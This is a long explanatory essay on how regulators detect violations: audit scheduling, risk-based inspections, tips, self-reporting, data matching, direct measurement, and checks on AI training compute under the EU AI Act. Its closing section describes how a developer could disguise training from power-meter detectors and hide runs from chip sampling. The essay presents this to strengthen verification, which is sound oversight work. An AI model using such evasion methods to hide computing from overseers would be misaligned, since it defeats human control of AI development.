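Random schedules sometimes leave long gaps between reviews, which firms may take as a sign that the regulator is short of resources. *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (Lukyanov, 2026) models firms that don't know whether the inspectorate is working normally or lacks the resources to do many audits. Each period without an audit makes a lack of resources seem more likely, and after enough of them a firm may decide to violate even though the inspectorate is trying as hard as it can.

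Suppose a firm thinks there is a 20% chance that the inspectorate can review it in only 5% of quarters, and an 80% chance that it can do so in 30%. The firm initially puts the chance of a review in the next quarter at 25%. After a year without a review, its estimate falls to 19%, and after two years to 11%.

A clean audit has the opposite effect, because it shows that the inspectorate can carry out audits. Setting a maximum gap between reviews would also prevent the longest periods without one. This is a reason to mix fixed and random reviews that doesn't depend on the value of the information, though so far only theory supports it.

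### Putting the riskiest cases first

A regulator can also detect some violations sooner by changing the order of its reviews. Chicago tested this with its restaurants. The city routinely inspects more than 16,000 food establishments once or twice a year. In 2015, city data scientists and outside partners built a model to predict which inspections would find a critical violation, the kind most likely to make diners ill. The model used past violations, nearby crime and sanitation records, the weather, and which group of inspectors would visit.

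The team tested the model in a simulation. They trained it on inspections from September 2011 to April 2014, then reordered the actual inspections from September and October 2014 so that the riskiest came first, keeping the number on each day the same. *Fair Decision-Making for Food Inspections* (Singh, Shah and colleagues, 2021) reports that inspectors would have found critical violations seven days earlier on average.

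Seven days is a sizeable gain in a two-month window, where inspections in random order would find violations after about 30 days on average. However, the team did not directly measure a cut in the detection lag. Nobody knew when each violation had begun, so the team counted from 1 September, the first day of the window. It also had to assume that an inspector arriving on the new date would have found the same violation, which is doubtful for something like food left at the wrong temperature.

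#### What the model had learned

Singh and colleagues found that much of the gain came from differences between inspectors. The city had sorted inspectors into six groups by how often they reported critical violations, and the rates ranged from 2.5% of inspections in the lowest group to 41% in the highest. Restaurants that more than one group had inspected showed the same pattern, so the difference was mainly due to the inspectors rather than the restaurants.

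The model therefore tended to move a restaurant up the list because a strict inspector was due to visit it. Inspectors work in limited parts of the city, so whole areas moved up or down together. When Singh and colleagues repeated the exercise over 16 60-day periods, four of Chicago's nine regions had earlier detection than the city average and five had later. Two of those five were at least ten days behind the average, whereas all nine regions had been close to it under the original schedule.

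In an earlier independent analysis, Kannan, Shapiro and Bilgic objected to the use of inspector groups as unfair to the restaurants. According to Singh and colleagues, the three also questioned whether the model's assumptions held in practice and argued for richer data.

Retraining the model to be fairer reduced the regional gaps without removing them. Two simpler changes worked better. The city could hide the inspector's identity when the model makes its predictions, or use the model only to reorder each inspector's own list. Both kept a good balance between speed and fairness.

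The differences in reporting rates between groups of inspectors matter more for detection than the seven days do. If the strictest group reported only real violations and all groups saw similar kitchens, the most lenient group would be finding about 6% of the violations present. An inspector from that group, visiting twice a year, would then take about eight years on average to report a lasting violation. Chicago might gain far more by training inspectors to a common standard than by changing the order of their visits.

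#### Keeping some reviews random

Risk-ordering has another weakness: if it sets the whole schedule, firms that the model rates as safe may never be reviewed. Suppose 500 of 10,000 firms are in violation and the regulator can review 1,000 a year. Its model flags 1,000 firms, including 200 of the violators. The table assumes that reviews find every violation.

| Use of the 1,000 reviews | Violators found among flagged firms | Violators found among the rest | Total |
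|---|---|---|---|
| All random | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| All on flagged firms | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| 700 on flagged firms, 300 random among the rest | 140 | 10 | 150 |

With the split, the regulator makes 50 fewer detections in the first year. But it learns that about 3% of the supposedly safe firms are in violation, which it would not have learned from the model, and it gets unbiased cases for retraining the model. Firms that learn how to look safe also face some chance of a visit.

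### From the deadline to a schedule

To set a schedule, the regulator first estimates how long a violation can continue before it does serious harm. It then subtracts the review lag and the time needed to make the violator stop from that estimate. Suppose a hidden leak at a chemical plant would reach the drinking water after 12 months, a review takes two months, and shutting off the leak takes one. The regulator then has nine months to select the plant for a review that will find the leak.

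If each review has an independent 80% chance of finding a leak, one review in nine months is not enough for a regulator that wants to catch 95% of leaks. The table shows three schedules that reach that level. The last column covers a different violation, a three-month episode that leaves no trace and that the plant times to avoid any review dates it knows.

| Schedule | Reviews per plant a year | Lasting leak found in time | Timed episode found |
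|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, every 4.5 months | 2.7 | 96% | 0% |
| Fixed every 9 months, plus random ones averaging one every 5 months | 3.7 | 95% | 38% |
| All random, averaging one every 2.4 months | 5.0 | 95% | 63% |

The choice between fixed and random reviews depends on which violation the regulator fears more. If leaks come from worn equipment that the plant would willingly repair, a fixed schedule is adequate and costs about half as much as a random one. If plants save money by releasing waste on purpose, the regulator should pay for random reviews or require records that preserve the evidence until the next fixed review.

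A shorter review lag lets the regulator review less often under any schedule. If it cut the review from two months to two weeks, it would have ten and a half months instead of nine, and could space the fixed reviews 5.25 months apart.

The method suits a regulator with a few hundred plants better than one with hundreds of thousands of claimants. A state that reviews one household in 400 each year, as Ruth's does, cannot meet a detection deadline of months by changing the review dates. It needs a cheaper check that it can apply to every household.

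## Finding violations that the sample misses

If a state discovers a claimant's hidden job, it usually does so by some means other than a sampled review. A neighbour may report the claimant, she may admit to the job, or a computer may find her name in an employer's records. Regulators can also measure the results of some violations directly, such as exhaust emissions, without relying on what the regulated party reported. These methods find different violators and vary widely in speed, cost, false alarms and intrusion on privacy.

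### Tips

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners surveys its investigators every two years about frauds that people commit against their own employers. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. The median fraud lasted 12 months before anyone detected it, and 43% of the cases came to light through a tip.

| How the fraud came to light | Share of cases | Median duration |
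|---|---|---|
| Surveillance or monitoring | 2% | 6 months |
| Automated monitoring of transactions | 3% | 7 months |
| Account reconciliation | 5% | 8 months |
| Tip | 43% | 12 months |
| Internal audit | 15% | 12 months |
| Management review | 13% | 12 months |
| External audit | 2% | 18 months |
| Notice from the police | 2% | 24 months |

ACFE concludes that active methods can uncover fraud up to four times faster than waiting to hear about it. The durations don't justify so strong a claim, because different methods find different frauds. Software can spot duplicate payments early, while the police may call about a well-hidden bribe that the employer's own checks have missed for years. An employer who buys the software may still learn of the bribe from the police.

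The cases are also far from a random sample. Investigators answered an open online survey, and each described the largest fraud they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. Larger frauds tend to last longer. The median loss was $40,000 for frauds caught within six months and $1.1 million for those that lasted more than five years, so asking for the largest case probably makes the median duration too long. Leaving out undiscovered frauds probably makes it too short, and nobody knows which effect is bigger.

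Frauds lasted a median of 11 months at employers with a hotline or other formal way to report fraud, compared with 17 months at employers without one. Some of that gap may come from other controls that employers with hotlines are also likely to have.

More than half the tips came from employees, and almost a third came from customers and vendors. These people can see a fraud as it happens. Fewer people can tell that Ruth is hiding a job, because her employer may not know that she draws food benefits and her neighbours may not know what she told the state.

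Tips take little effort to receive, but somebody has to check them. If reviews find every violation, following up tips catches more violators per review than random selection when the share of accurate tips exceeds the violation rate. Suppose a review takes eight hours, one tip in ten is right, and 5% of households are in breach. The state then spends an average of 80 hours per violator found through tips, compared with 160 hours through random reviews. Nine in ten of the reviews prompted by tips fall on people whom a neighbour has accused wrongly, perhaps out of spite.

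A regulator that relies on tips alone can miss many violations. Until 2007, Norway's environmental agency considered auditing importers of goods with hazardous substances only when it received a tip. It then began choosing firms at random within groups, and inspectors found at least one violation in 54% of their visits (Telle 2012, *Monitoring and enforcement of environmental regulations*). The agency had sampled more of the firms it considered potentially harmful, so the violation rate across all importers may have been lower.

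### What firms admit

The Norwegian programme was also an experiment in self-reporting. The agency had a list of about 2,000 firms that imported electronics, toys and other manufactured goods from Asia, and randomly assigned some to a visit and others to a self-audit. Both groups used the same form, which an official completed during a visit and a self-auditing firm filled in and posted back. Between 2008 and 2010, the agency carried out 114 visits and 420 self-audits.

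The self-audits revealed a violation at 30% of firms, and the visits did at 54%. Because the agency assigned the two types of audit at random, the two groups should have had about the same number of violations. If the visits found every violator, the self-audits had a review sensitivity of about 56%. If the visits missed some, it was lower. Telle says the self-audits detected violations at 80% fewer firms, but the drop from 54% to 30% is 44%.

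Some firms may have failed to report violations only because they didn't understand the rules. The working paper calls the gap evasive reporting, while the journal version, Telle (2013), uses the more neutral term under-reporting. The agency did not record how serious each violation was, so the experiment can't show whether firms left out the worst ones.

Visits also changed firms' behaviour more than self-audits did. A visit lowered the chance of finding a violation at the firm the following year by 28 percentage points, compared with 12 for a self-audit. A letter warning randomly chosen firms that audits would become more frequent had no effect. Telle attributes this to the agency's habit of giving violators a warning first, which left firms with little to lose by waiting until an inspector came.

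Norwegian firms had to return the form, but under the US Environmental Protection Agency's audit policy, firms choose whether to disclose a violation. Most of the violations they disclose are reporting and record-keeping breaches. According to Pfaff and colleagues, 511 of the 600 disclosed violations that the EPA once highlighted concerned one telephone company, GTE, which had failed to notify the authorities about batteries containing sulphuric acid at 229 sites. A missing notice can matter, for instance to firefighters who don't know that a site contains acid. But before applying its discount, the EPA proposed lower fines for disclosed violations than for those it found itself, which suggests that most disclosed violations were minor.

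GTE's disclosure may still have helped the EPA find similar violations elsewhere. Soon afterwards, the agency reached agreements with ten other telecommunications companies covering 1,300 violations at more than 400 facilities, again mostly failures to report. A regulator can learn from one firm's admission what to look for across an industry, even if the violation is trivial.

A firm that never looks for violations has nothing to disclose. To encourage firms to look, the EPA waives the whole punitive part of the fine for a violation found through a systematic audit, and 75% of it for one found some other way. The firm may still have to pay the part of the fine based on what it gained by breaking the rule.

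A regulator might also use disclosures to decide where it can inspect less. In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short (2008) studied facilities subject to the Clean Air Act that had joined the audit policy. Facilities that committed to policing themselves had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution, and regulators scrutinized them less. Both effects were strong at facilities with clean past records, but the study found no evidence of either at facilities with worse records. The abstract of the published version, Toffel and Short (2011), reports better compliance and environmental performance among disclosing firms in general and doesn't mention a difference by past record.

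The working paper's result suggests that regulators should not relax their checks on a firm with a poor record just because it has disclosed a violation. Even when a firm has a good record, inspecting it less often means regulators take longer to find any violations it has not disclosed.

### Matching every claim with other records

Data matching doesn't depend on people being willing to report violations. American states use it to find people who claim unemployment benefit after starting work. In its account of a pilot match with the National Directory of New Hires, the Department of Labor reported that claimants' earnings while on benefit accounted for nearly $1 billion, or 27.2%, of the $3.6 billion in improper unemployment payments in fiscal year 2004.

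Congress created the National Directory of New Hires in 1996 to help child support agencies find parents who owed money. It contains personal and financial data on nearly every working American, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Directory of New Hires* (2025). A new employee fills in a tax form called a W-4, and the employer sends details from it to the state's directory, which passes them to the national one. The national directory also holds quarterly wage records and unemployment claims. It added about 793 million records in fiscal year 2018, according to an earlier edition of the Congressional Research Service's *The National Directory of New Hires* (2019).

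A state checks its claimants by sending their names and Social Security numbers for comparison with the directory. A "hit" occurs when a claimant's date of hire falls in a period for which the state paid benefits. States could run the same check against their own directories, but they would miss claimants who had taken jobs in another state.

#### How old the records are

Employers must report a new employee within 20 days of hire, though some states require it sooner, according to the Administration for Children and Families' *New Hire Reporting*. Federal law then gives the state five business days to enter the record and three more to forward it, so a record can be about a month old when it reaches the national directory.

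Suppose a man on unemployment benefit starts a warehouse job on 3 March and keeps claiming. If his employer reports the hire on the last permitted day, 23 March, his record should reach the national directory in early April. A state that checks its claimants against the directory every week would find him by about 9 April, 37 days after he started work. He might have collected five weekly payments by then. The sampled reviews that measure the programme's error rate would probably never include him.

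The wage file is slower because each record covers a full quarter. If he had started in early April, his wages could not appear until July. But the wage file can show a job he already had when he became eligible for benefits, which the new-hire file would miss.

Neither file would help if his employer paid him in cash and reported nothing. Self-employed contractors don't fill in a W-4, so a contractor who drives for a ride-hailing app would not appear in the new-hire file either.

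#### Why a hit needs a human check

A hit shows only that an employer reported hiring someone with the claimant's details. The claimant may have declared the job, or accepted it and never started. The employer may have entered the wrong date or mistyped a Social Security number, or someone else may be working under the claimant's stolen number. Before cutting a benefit, US law on data matching generally requires an agency to verify the information independently and give the person a chance to contest it.

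The number of false alarms depends heavily on how many claimants are honest. Let *v* be the share of claimants who hide a job, *h* the chance that the match flags one of them, and *a* the chance that it flags an honest claimant. The share of hits that are real is

*vh* ÷ [*vh* + (1 − *v*)*a*]

In a hypothetical state with 100,000 claimants, 3% hide a job. The match flags 90% of them, along with 4% of honest claimants. This produces 2,700 correct flags and 3,880 false ones, so only 41% of the flags are correct.

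Suppose that 3,000 of the hits were honest claimants who had already declared their jobs. Comparing the hits with declared earnings before anyone contacts a claimant would remove those cases and raise the share of hits that are violations to 75%. If each remaining hit takes half an hour to check, the state would need about 1,800 hours to find 2,700 violators. Finding as many through random sampling would require 90,000 full reviews.

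The Department of Labor reports that Missouri sorts its matches into high and low priority so that staff can start with the most important. In its plan for reducing errors, the department also advises states to contact a claimant immediately after a match and explain that there may be an overpayment. A quick call can stop wrong payments that might otherwise continue while a match sits in a queue for six months.

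Matching also exposes many honest people's records in order to find a few violators. Before re-establishing the unemployment match in 2020, the Department of Health and Human Services had to publish a notice and invite comments under the Privacy Act, but most claimants probably never see such notices.

### Measuring the result directly

Some violations leave physical traces that a regulator can measure without relying on anyone's records, just as an electricity meter could help check a data centre owner's reports. The measurement may cover every case at once, as satellite images of farmland do, or capture only the combined effect of all violators.

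#### Farm aid in the European Union

The EU pays farmers partly according to how much land they farm and what they do with it. Farmers declare their fields and crops each year. Under the older system, national agencies generally had to inspect at least 5% of claimants a year, in the field or on detailed aerial or satellite images. An agency that picked 5% of farms at random each year would take 20 years on average to inspect a particular farm.

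Since 2018, EU rules have allowed agencies to use continuous satellite monitoring instead, and since 2023 they have required member states to run such a system for area-based payments. The Sentinel-2 satellites photograph each field about every five days when there is no cloud, and the radar on Sentinel-1 works through cloud. Software compares how a field changes over the season with how the declared crop should grow. If a farmer had to mow a meadow by 31 July, the images could show within a week or two whether he did, while an inspector who came in October would probably be unable to tell.

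Regulators can't settle every case from the images. Sentinel-2's sharpest pixels are 10 metres wide, so a strip of land 20 metres across spans only two pixels, and its signal mixes with that of the neighbouring fields. Some conditions, such as limits on pesticides, are hard or impossible to check from space. A claimant who declares someone else's pasture may also look compliant, because the land is in fact pasture.

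If an agency monitors a million fields and the software wrongly flags 2% of them, staff have 20,000 false warnings to resolve. They can ask farmers to send a photograph stamped with its time and location, which is much cheaper than a visit. Early detection also lets farmers correct some mistakes before the agency decides on a payment, and so avoid a penalty. But the agency has to observe every farmer regularly, including the great majority who have done nothing wrong.

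#### Volkswagen's diesel cars

In the United States, car makers test their own vehicles in a laboratory and report the results to the EPA, which retests some of them. From 2008, Volkswagen sold diesel cars there with software that detected when a car was being tested. The cars controlled their emissions in the laboratory and released far more nitrogen oxides on the road.

More frequent laboratory tests would not have helped, because their review sensitivity for this violation was close to zero.

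Researchers at West Virginia University found the excess emissions by measuring exhaust gases with portable equipment while the cars were moving. They tested three diesel cars in 2013 and published the results in May 2014. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit and another emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. The third car, from another maker, generally stayed within it.

A high reading on the road didn't prove that Volkswagen had cheated, because speed, hills and temperature all affect emissions. The company blamed technical problems and recalled cars in December 2014 for a software update. California's regulator tested the updated cars and found their emissions were still too high. Volkswagen admitted the deception to regulators in early September 2015, and the EPA issued a notice of violation on 18 September. The detection lag was about seven years, including the 16 months after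 the university published its measurements.

#### Secret production of CFC-11

CFC-11, a gas once common in refrigerators and insulating foam, destroys the ozone layer. Countries report how much of it they produce under the Montreal Protocol, which required production for almost all uses to end worldwide by 2010. Reported production was close to zero by then.

Scientists at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and their colleagues measured CFC-11 in air samples from remote sites around the world. After 2012, its concentration fell only about half as fast as before. In May 2018 they reported that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25%, and that new, unreported production was the likely cause.

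The increase was hard to see because the air already contained more than five million tonnes of CFC-11. An extra 13,000 tonnes a year changed that total by about a quarter of one percent. Old foam and refrigerators were also still leaking the gas, and winds can shift concentrations from year to year. The scientists had to rule out both explanations before attributing the increase to new production.

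Global measurements of CFC-11 revealed the violation but could not identify who was responsible. Investigators from an environmental group reported in July 2018 that Chinese foam factories were using the gas. In May 2019, another team used air measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace 40% to 60% of the global increase in emissions to eastern China. Later measurements showed that global emissions had fallen sharply by 2019.

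| | Volkswagen | CFC-11 |
|---|---|---|
| Onset | 2008 | About 2012 or 2013 |
| Published measurements show a problem | May 2014 | May 2018 |
| Regulators or scientists identify a source | September 2015 | May 2019 |
| Time from onset to that point | About 7 years | 6 to 7 years |

Both lags were long mainly because the measurements came late or the signal was faint. Portable testing equipment existed well before 2013, so routine road tests could have exposed Volkswagen years earlier. More monitoring stations near industrial regions would probably have helped most with CFC-11, since a plume is much easier to detect before it mixes with the rest of the atmosphere.

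### Using several methods together

A regulator can assign each method to the violations it is best at finding.

| Method | Finds best | Speed | False alarms | Money and privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tips | Violations with witnesses | Median of 12 months for frauds against employers | Mistaken or malicious accusations | Cheap to receive but slow to check; can expose both the accused and the informant |
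| Voluntary disclosure | Breaches that are cheap to admit | Within 21 days of discovery under the EPA policy, with no limit on the time before discovery | Few | Cheap, apart from the fines forgone; little intrusion |
| Data matching | Income that someone else has recorded | About five weeks for a new job | Often many until staff or software screen the hits | Cheap per claim; requires records on honest people too |
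| Direct measurement | Physical results that a false report can't change | Days or weeks for a field, years for Volkswagen and CFC-11 | Weather, natural variation and faulty readings | Equipment and expert analysis; privacy cost ranges from almost none for air samples to constant observation of farms |

If the methods work independently, the chance that at least one finds a violator in a year is 1 minus the product of their chances of missing him. The figures below are invented for two claimants, one on an employer's payroll and one who works for cash.

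| Yearly chance of detection | Payroll job | Cash job |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled review | 0.25% | 0.1% |
| Tip | 3% | 3% |
| Data match | 80% | 0% |
| All three together | 80.6% | 3.1% |

The tip adds less than one percentage point to what matching and sampling would achieve for the payroll job, but it cuts the mean wait for the cash job from 1,000 years to about 32. A state with a good matching system should therefore direct its fraud hotline towards cash work and other income that no database contains.

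The state can use the random sample to measure how well the other methods work. Suppose reviewers find 50 households with hidden jobs, and the state's matching system had already flagged 30 of them. Matching then probably finds between about 46% and 74% of the violations that a review can recognise. The 20 it missed are the most useful to study, because the state can learn from them which records to add to the match.

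## Checking reports of AI computing power

Few companies train the largest AI models, so a regulator could review them all, but a training run may be over in 90 days. Governments still depend mainly on the developers for information about these runs. By contrast, a state that reviews one food-aid household in 400 has far too many claimants to check them all, but an unreported job can last for years, which gives reviewers more time to find it.

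### Why the law counts arithmetic

To train a model, a developer runs huge amounts of data through it and adjusts it slightly after each batch. Regulators measure this work in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as an addition. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, models trained with more data and computing power have become more capable, so regulators can use the total to identify models that may be dangerous enough to need closer scrutiny.

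Computing power is also easier to regulate than data or algorithms, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) explains. Training needs buildings full of specialised chips that use a lot of electricity, governments can restrict who buys the chips, and the total computing power used is a number that a law can refer to.

Developers can also usually predict the total computing power a training run will use. A recital of the EU's AI Act (reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu) says that they allocate computing power in advance and can therefore tell before training ends whether a model will cross a threshold. This means a developer can report a training run before it begins.

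If each chip does 400 trillion useful operations a second, a developer with 7,000 chips would reach 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold, in 41 days. With 70,000 chips, it would take about four days.

### What developers must report

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model, one that can do many tasks, poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. Crossing the threshold is legal but brings extra duties, including safety evaluations, cybersecurity and incident reporting. The European Commission's *Article 52*, the text of the rule as of 27 July 2026, requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that the model will cross it. This period is the notification clock, the legal time limit for reporting an event.

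A developer can argue in its notice that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, if the Commission rejects this argument, the extra duties apply from when the model crossed the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model that nobody reported as posing systemic risk, even if it is below the threshold.

The notification duty has applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not impose fines until 2 August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models they released before August 2025 into compliance. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed other parts of the Act in July 2026, but Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists the duties on general-purpose models among those already in force.

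#### The Commission's first requests

*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The Commission began with formal requests for information. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers, dates the first requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August.

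Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One covered safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data, and also covered how they complied with copyright law. Neither set was mainly about checking how much computing power developers had used, though developers must record this and show the record to the Commission on request.

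According to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), the Commission was still reviewing the replies in October, and a request is not evidence of a violation. If the replies are inadequate, the Commission can evaluate a model itself. It has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which could help it find unreported runs.

#### The American order

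For a little over a year, the United States required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The rule, Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, also covered very large computing clusters. It provided only a limited test of reporting, because no publicly known model had reached 10^26 operations when analysts first studied the order.

The president revoked the order in January 2025. Export controls on advanced chips remained, but Ansari notes that they provide no way to verify what a buyer does with the chips. The UK relies on developers to submit models for testing voluntarily. Ansari found that, as of April 2026, the EU, the US and the UK all lacked an independent way to check that a reported figure was accurate or that a developer had disclosed every run.

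### When the regulator would learn of a run

Suppose a developer trains a model for 90 days without telling anyone, and an inspector visits once a year on a random date. The visit has about a one-in-four chance of falling during the run (90 ÷ 365). If the inspector would recognise the run only half the time, the chance of detection falls to about one in eight. The regulator would need 11 visits a year, on independently chosen random dates, to have a 95% chance of at least one falling during the run.

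Periodic reports can also come too late. If a 90-day run starts on 1 January and reports are due 30 days after the end of each quarter, the regulator learns of it on about day 120, a month after it ended. A run that starts later in the quarter is reported sooner after it starts, but a developer can choose the start date. If start dates were random, about a third of runs would be over by the time the report arrived, and the rest would have 30 days left on average.

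Reports are due sooner under the EU's two-week deadline, but how much sooner depends on when the developer knows that the model will cross the threshold. The table shows the deadlines for a 90-day run on the chips described earlier.

| Reporting rule | Report due |
|---|---|
| Notice when the developer commits the chips | Before the run starts |
| EU notice, if the developer knows from the start that the run will cross | Day 14 |
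| EU notice counted from the crossing, 7,000 chips | Day 55 |
| EU notice counted from the crossing, 3,500 chips | Day 97 |
| Quarterly report, for a run that starts with the quarter | Day 120 |

A developer that has planned its training run properly should usually meet the 14-day deadline. The later EU dates matter when a developer is unsure how long it will train, or claims to have been unsure. In *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, a report for the Commission's research centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) propose requiring notice when a developer commits resources to the main training run. They also want clearer guidance on how certain a developer must be before the 14 days begin. Both changes would make it harder to excuse a late notice.

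If the developer sends no notice, the violation begins when the notice becomes overdue. In the 14-day case, the regulator then has 76 days to catch the run in progress.

#### Stopping a run and proving it happened

An inspector who wants to stop a training run has much less time than one who only needs to prove it happened. Suppose a treaty banned training above 10^25 FLOP, and inspectors needed two weeks to confirm a violation and halt the run. With 7,000 chips, the developer would cross the limit on day 41, so inspectors would have to visit at least once every 27 days. If they came later, they could still stop the run, but the developer would already have a model trained beyond the limit and could have copied it.

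To prove afterwards that a training run took place, the regulator needs only reliable records that survive until the next review. It can then fine the developer or require safety tests, even if the run ended months earlier.

Proof that arrives after a training run can still be useful under the AI Act, because the Act regulates large models without banning them. If the developer spends 60 days testing the model after a 90-day run, a report on day 120 still gives the regulator 30 days before the model's release. The detection deadline should therefore depend on when harm could begin, as it does in nuclear safeguards. Harm could begin before release if the developer uses the model internally or someone steals it.

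### Why sampling developers works badly

Suppose there are ten developers and the regulator picks two at random for review each year. If a review finds half of the violations present, a developer with a continuing violation has a 10% chance of being caught each year, and detection takes ten years on average. For a single 90-day run that leaves no records, the chance of detection is about 2.5%, because the regulator has to choose the right developer, review it during the run and recognise the violation.

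With only ten developers, the regulator can review them all.

| Reviews | Chance of finding a lasting violation within a year | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|
| Two developers a year, finding half of violations | 10% | 10 years |
| All ten once a year, finding half | 50% | 2 years |
| All ten every quarter, finding half | 94% | 6 months |
| All ten every quarter, finding 90% | Over 99% | 3.3 months |

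The last plan requires 40 reviews a year, fewer than Ruth's state completes in a month. Each would be far more complicated than a household review, but the number is still manageable. But the mean wait is longer than a 90-day run, so quarterly reviews would mostly help prove non-compliance after the run.

#### What to sample inside a company

Once the regulator reviews every developer, it can use random samples to check each one's records. Sampling chips instead of computing jobs can greatly reduce the number of records it has to check. Suppose a developer has 70,000 chips and secretly used 7,000 of them for a 90-day run, which is one of 5,000 jobs in its records. If reviewers pick jobs at random, they must check 4,750 to have a 95% chance of including the hidden run. If they pick chips at random, they need the records of only 29 for the same chance, because one chip in ten took part.

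If reviewers recognise the training in only half of the records they see, they need to sample 59 chips instead, provided that a good disguise doesn't fool them every time. The regulator must also draw the sample itself from a complete list of chips, because a training run on unlisted chips can't appear in the sample.

Reviewers can check the reported total by calculating it in two ways. Erben and colleagues describe one method based on the hardware and another based on the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A common approximation for the second is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, the fragments of text in the training data. Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens would therefore take about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

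If the developer's records show 7,000 chips in use for 90 days, the hardware method gives about 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The developer then has to explain nearly half of that total, which the parameter-based estimate doesn't account for. It may have trained a second model, or there may be an innocent explanation, such as failed experiments or chips that ran slower than expected. The comparison gives reviewers a specific discrepancy to investigate, but the parameter-based estimate is harder to make for some complex model designs.

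The European Commission may eventually do more of its checking inside companies. In its *Call for participants*, the Commission's AI Office asked experts for input on "embedded evaluations" of models with systemic risk.

### Technical checks

Paper records are only as reliable as the people who keep them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines how governments could check large-scale computing even if another state were determined to hide it. The working paper, which had not been peer-reviewed, draws on existing research and 18 expert interviews.

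Baker and colleagues separate checks on declared computing from searches for undeclared computing. For declared runs, inspectors need to confirm that the developer produced the model as it claimed and that the model has the required properties. To rule out undeclared runs, they need to account for all use of known data centres and look for hidden ones. Even a perfect audit of declared runs would miss a violation in an unlisted data centre.

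The paper proposes six layers of verification, each of which could eventually do the whole job on its own:

- security features inside AI chips that log what the chips do
- devices that intercept data passing between chips
- sensors outside the chips, such as power meters
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

If each layer had an independent 50% chance of exposing a violation, all six together would have a 98% chance. But several layers could fail for the same reason. If a small, loyal team kept the violation secret from whistleblower programmes, interviews and spies, those three layers together might be no more likely to expose it than one alone, and the chance for all six would fall to 94%.

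Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start soonest because they need little new technology, but their success depends on how many people know of the violation and how loyal those people are. Baker and colleagues expect developers could get around the chip features, network devices and sensors until engineers solve many research problems.

#### Signed records from chips

If chips kept trustworthy logs, regulators could prove a brief violation long after it happened. In one proposal that Ansari describes, the chip periodically saves a snapshot of the model it is training and computes a short digital fingerprint of the snapshot. The chip stores the fingerprint or sends it to a server the regulator trusts. Inspectors later choose some chips, collect their logs and compare them with the developer's account of its training runs. They could also repeat parts of the training to see whether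 they get the same results.

A cryptographic signature would show whether anyone had altered the log. The chip would sign each entry with a secret key the manufacturer built in, so the developer couldn't change an entry without invalidating its signature. The regulator would still have to trust the manufacturer and the software that made the entry, because a chip can put a valid signature on a false record.

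Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, already has some of the parts needed for on-chip controls: built-in keys and counters that track its operations. But its designers intended the counters for debugging, and software can access them. In the studies Ansari reviewed, the chip's secure mode also did not yet work across several chips at once, and large training runs use thousands. One estimate in the survey puts widespread use of proper on-chip controls five and a half to eight years away, with 18 months to four years for development and four more years to get them into enough data centres.

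Ansari rates 20 hardware-related mechanisms by how close they are to use. The table gives some of the most relevant ratings.

| Check | Maturity in April 2026 | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' usage and billing records | Usable now | Leave out developers' own data centres |
| Inspections of data centres | Usable now | Need many staff and can't be continuous |
| Power monitoring | Usable now for rough estimates | Other heavy computing can look similar |
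| Registry of advanced chips | Near term | Shows who has the chips, but not what they do |
| Counting operations inside the chip | Needs research and development | No working prototype |
| Cryptographic proof of training | Needs research and development | Methods are not yet efficient and provably secure |

#### Detecting training from electricity use

Power meters are attractive because the regulator can own them and install them outside the developer's equipment. During training, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls with them. When chips answer users' requests, the work usually has no single rhythm.

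In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) present a method they developed in October to find the rhythm of AI training in a datacentre's power use. This rhythm is harder to find than a fixed frequency because a slow or overheated chip can delay the others and change the pace. Their detector divides a five-minute power recording into short overlapping pieces and looks for a strong rhythm that shifts gradually from one piece to the next. Engineers use similar methods to track submarines by sound.

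Kimpson and colleagues tested the detector on simulated data centres. When the operator made no attempt to hide the training, the detector found at least 96% of runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The meter has to take at least two readings a second, because detection fell to 33% at one reading a second.

With a false-alarm rate of 1% for each of the 288 five-minute periods in a day, an innocent data centre would set off about three alarms daily. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combine the evidence from many periods before accusing anyone. This longer test has a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% per run. If a regulator restarted the test every day at 100 innocent sites, the regulator would still have to investigate about 37 false alarms a year.

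They also simulated operators who disguised their training. Most disguises had little effect. The most effective one hid 73% of five-minute periods, but the longer test still caught many of those runs:

| Time watched | Share of the best-disguised runs detected |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 44% |
| 6 hours | 75% |
| 24 hours | 87% |

Watching for longer would not catch all the rest, because in about one run in eight the evidence did not build up over time. The disguise also increased the computing power needed to get the same result, by 93% in an experiment with a very small language model. At that rate, a 90-day run would take about 174 days on the same chips. Nobody has shown that the increase would be as large for a frontier model.

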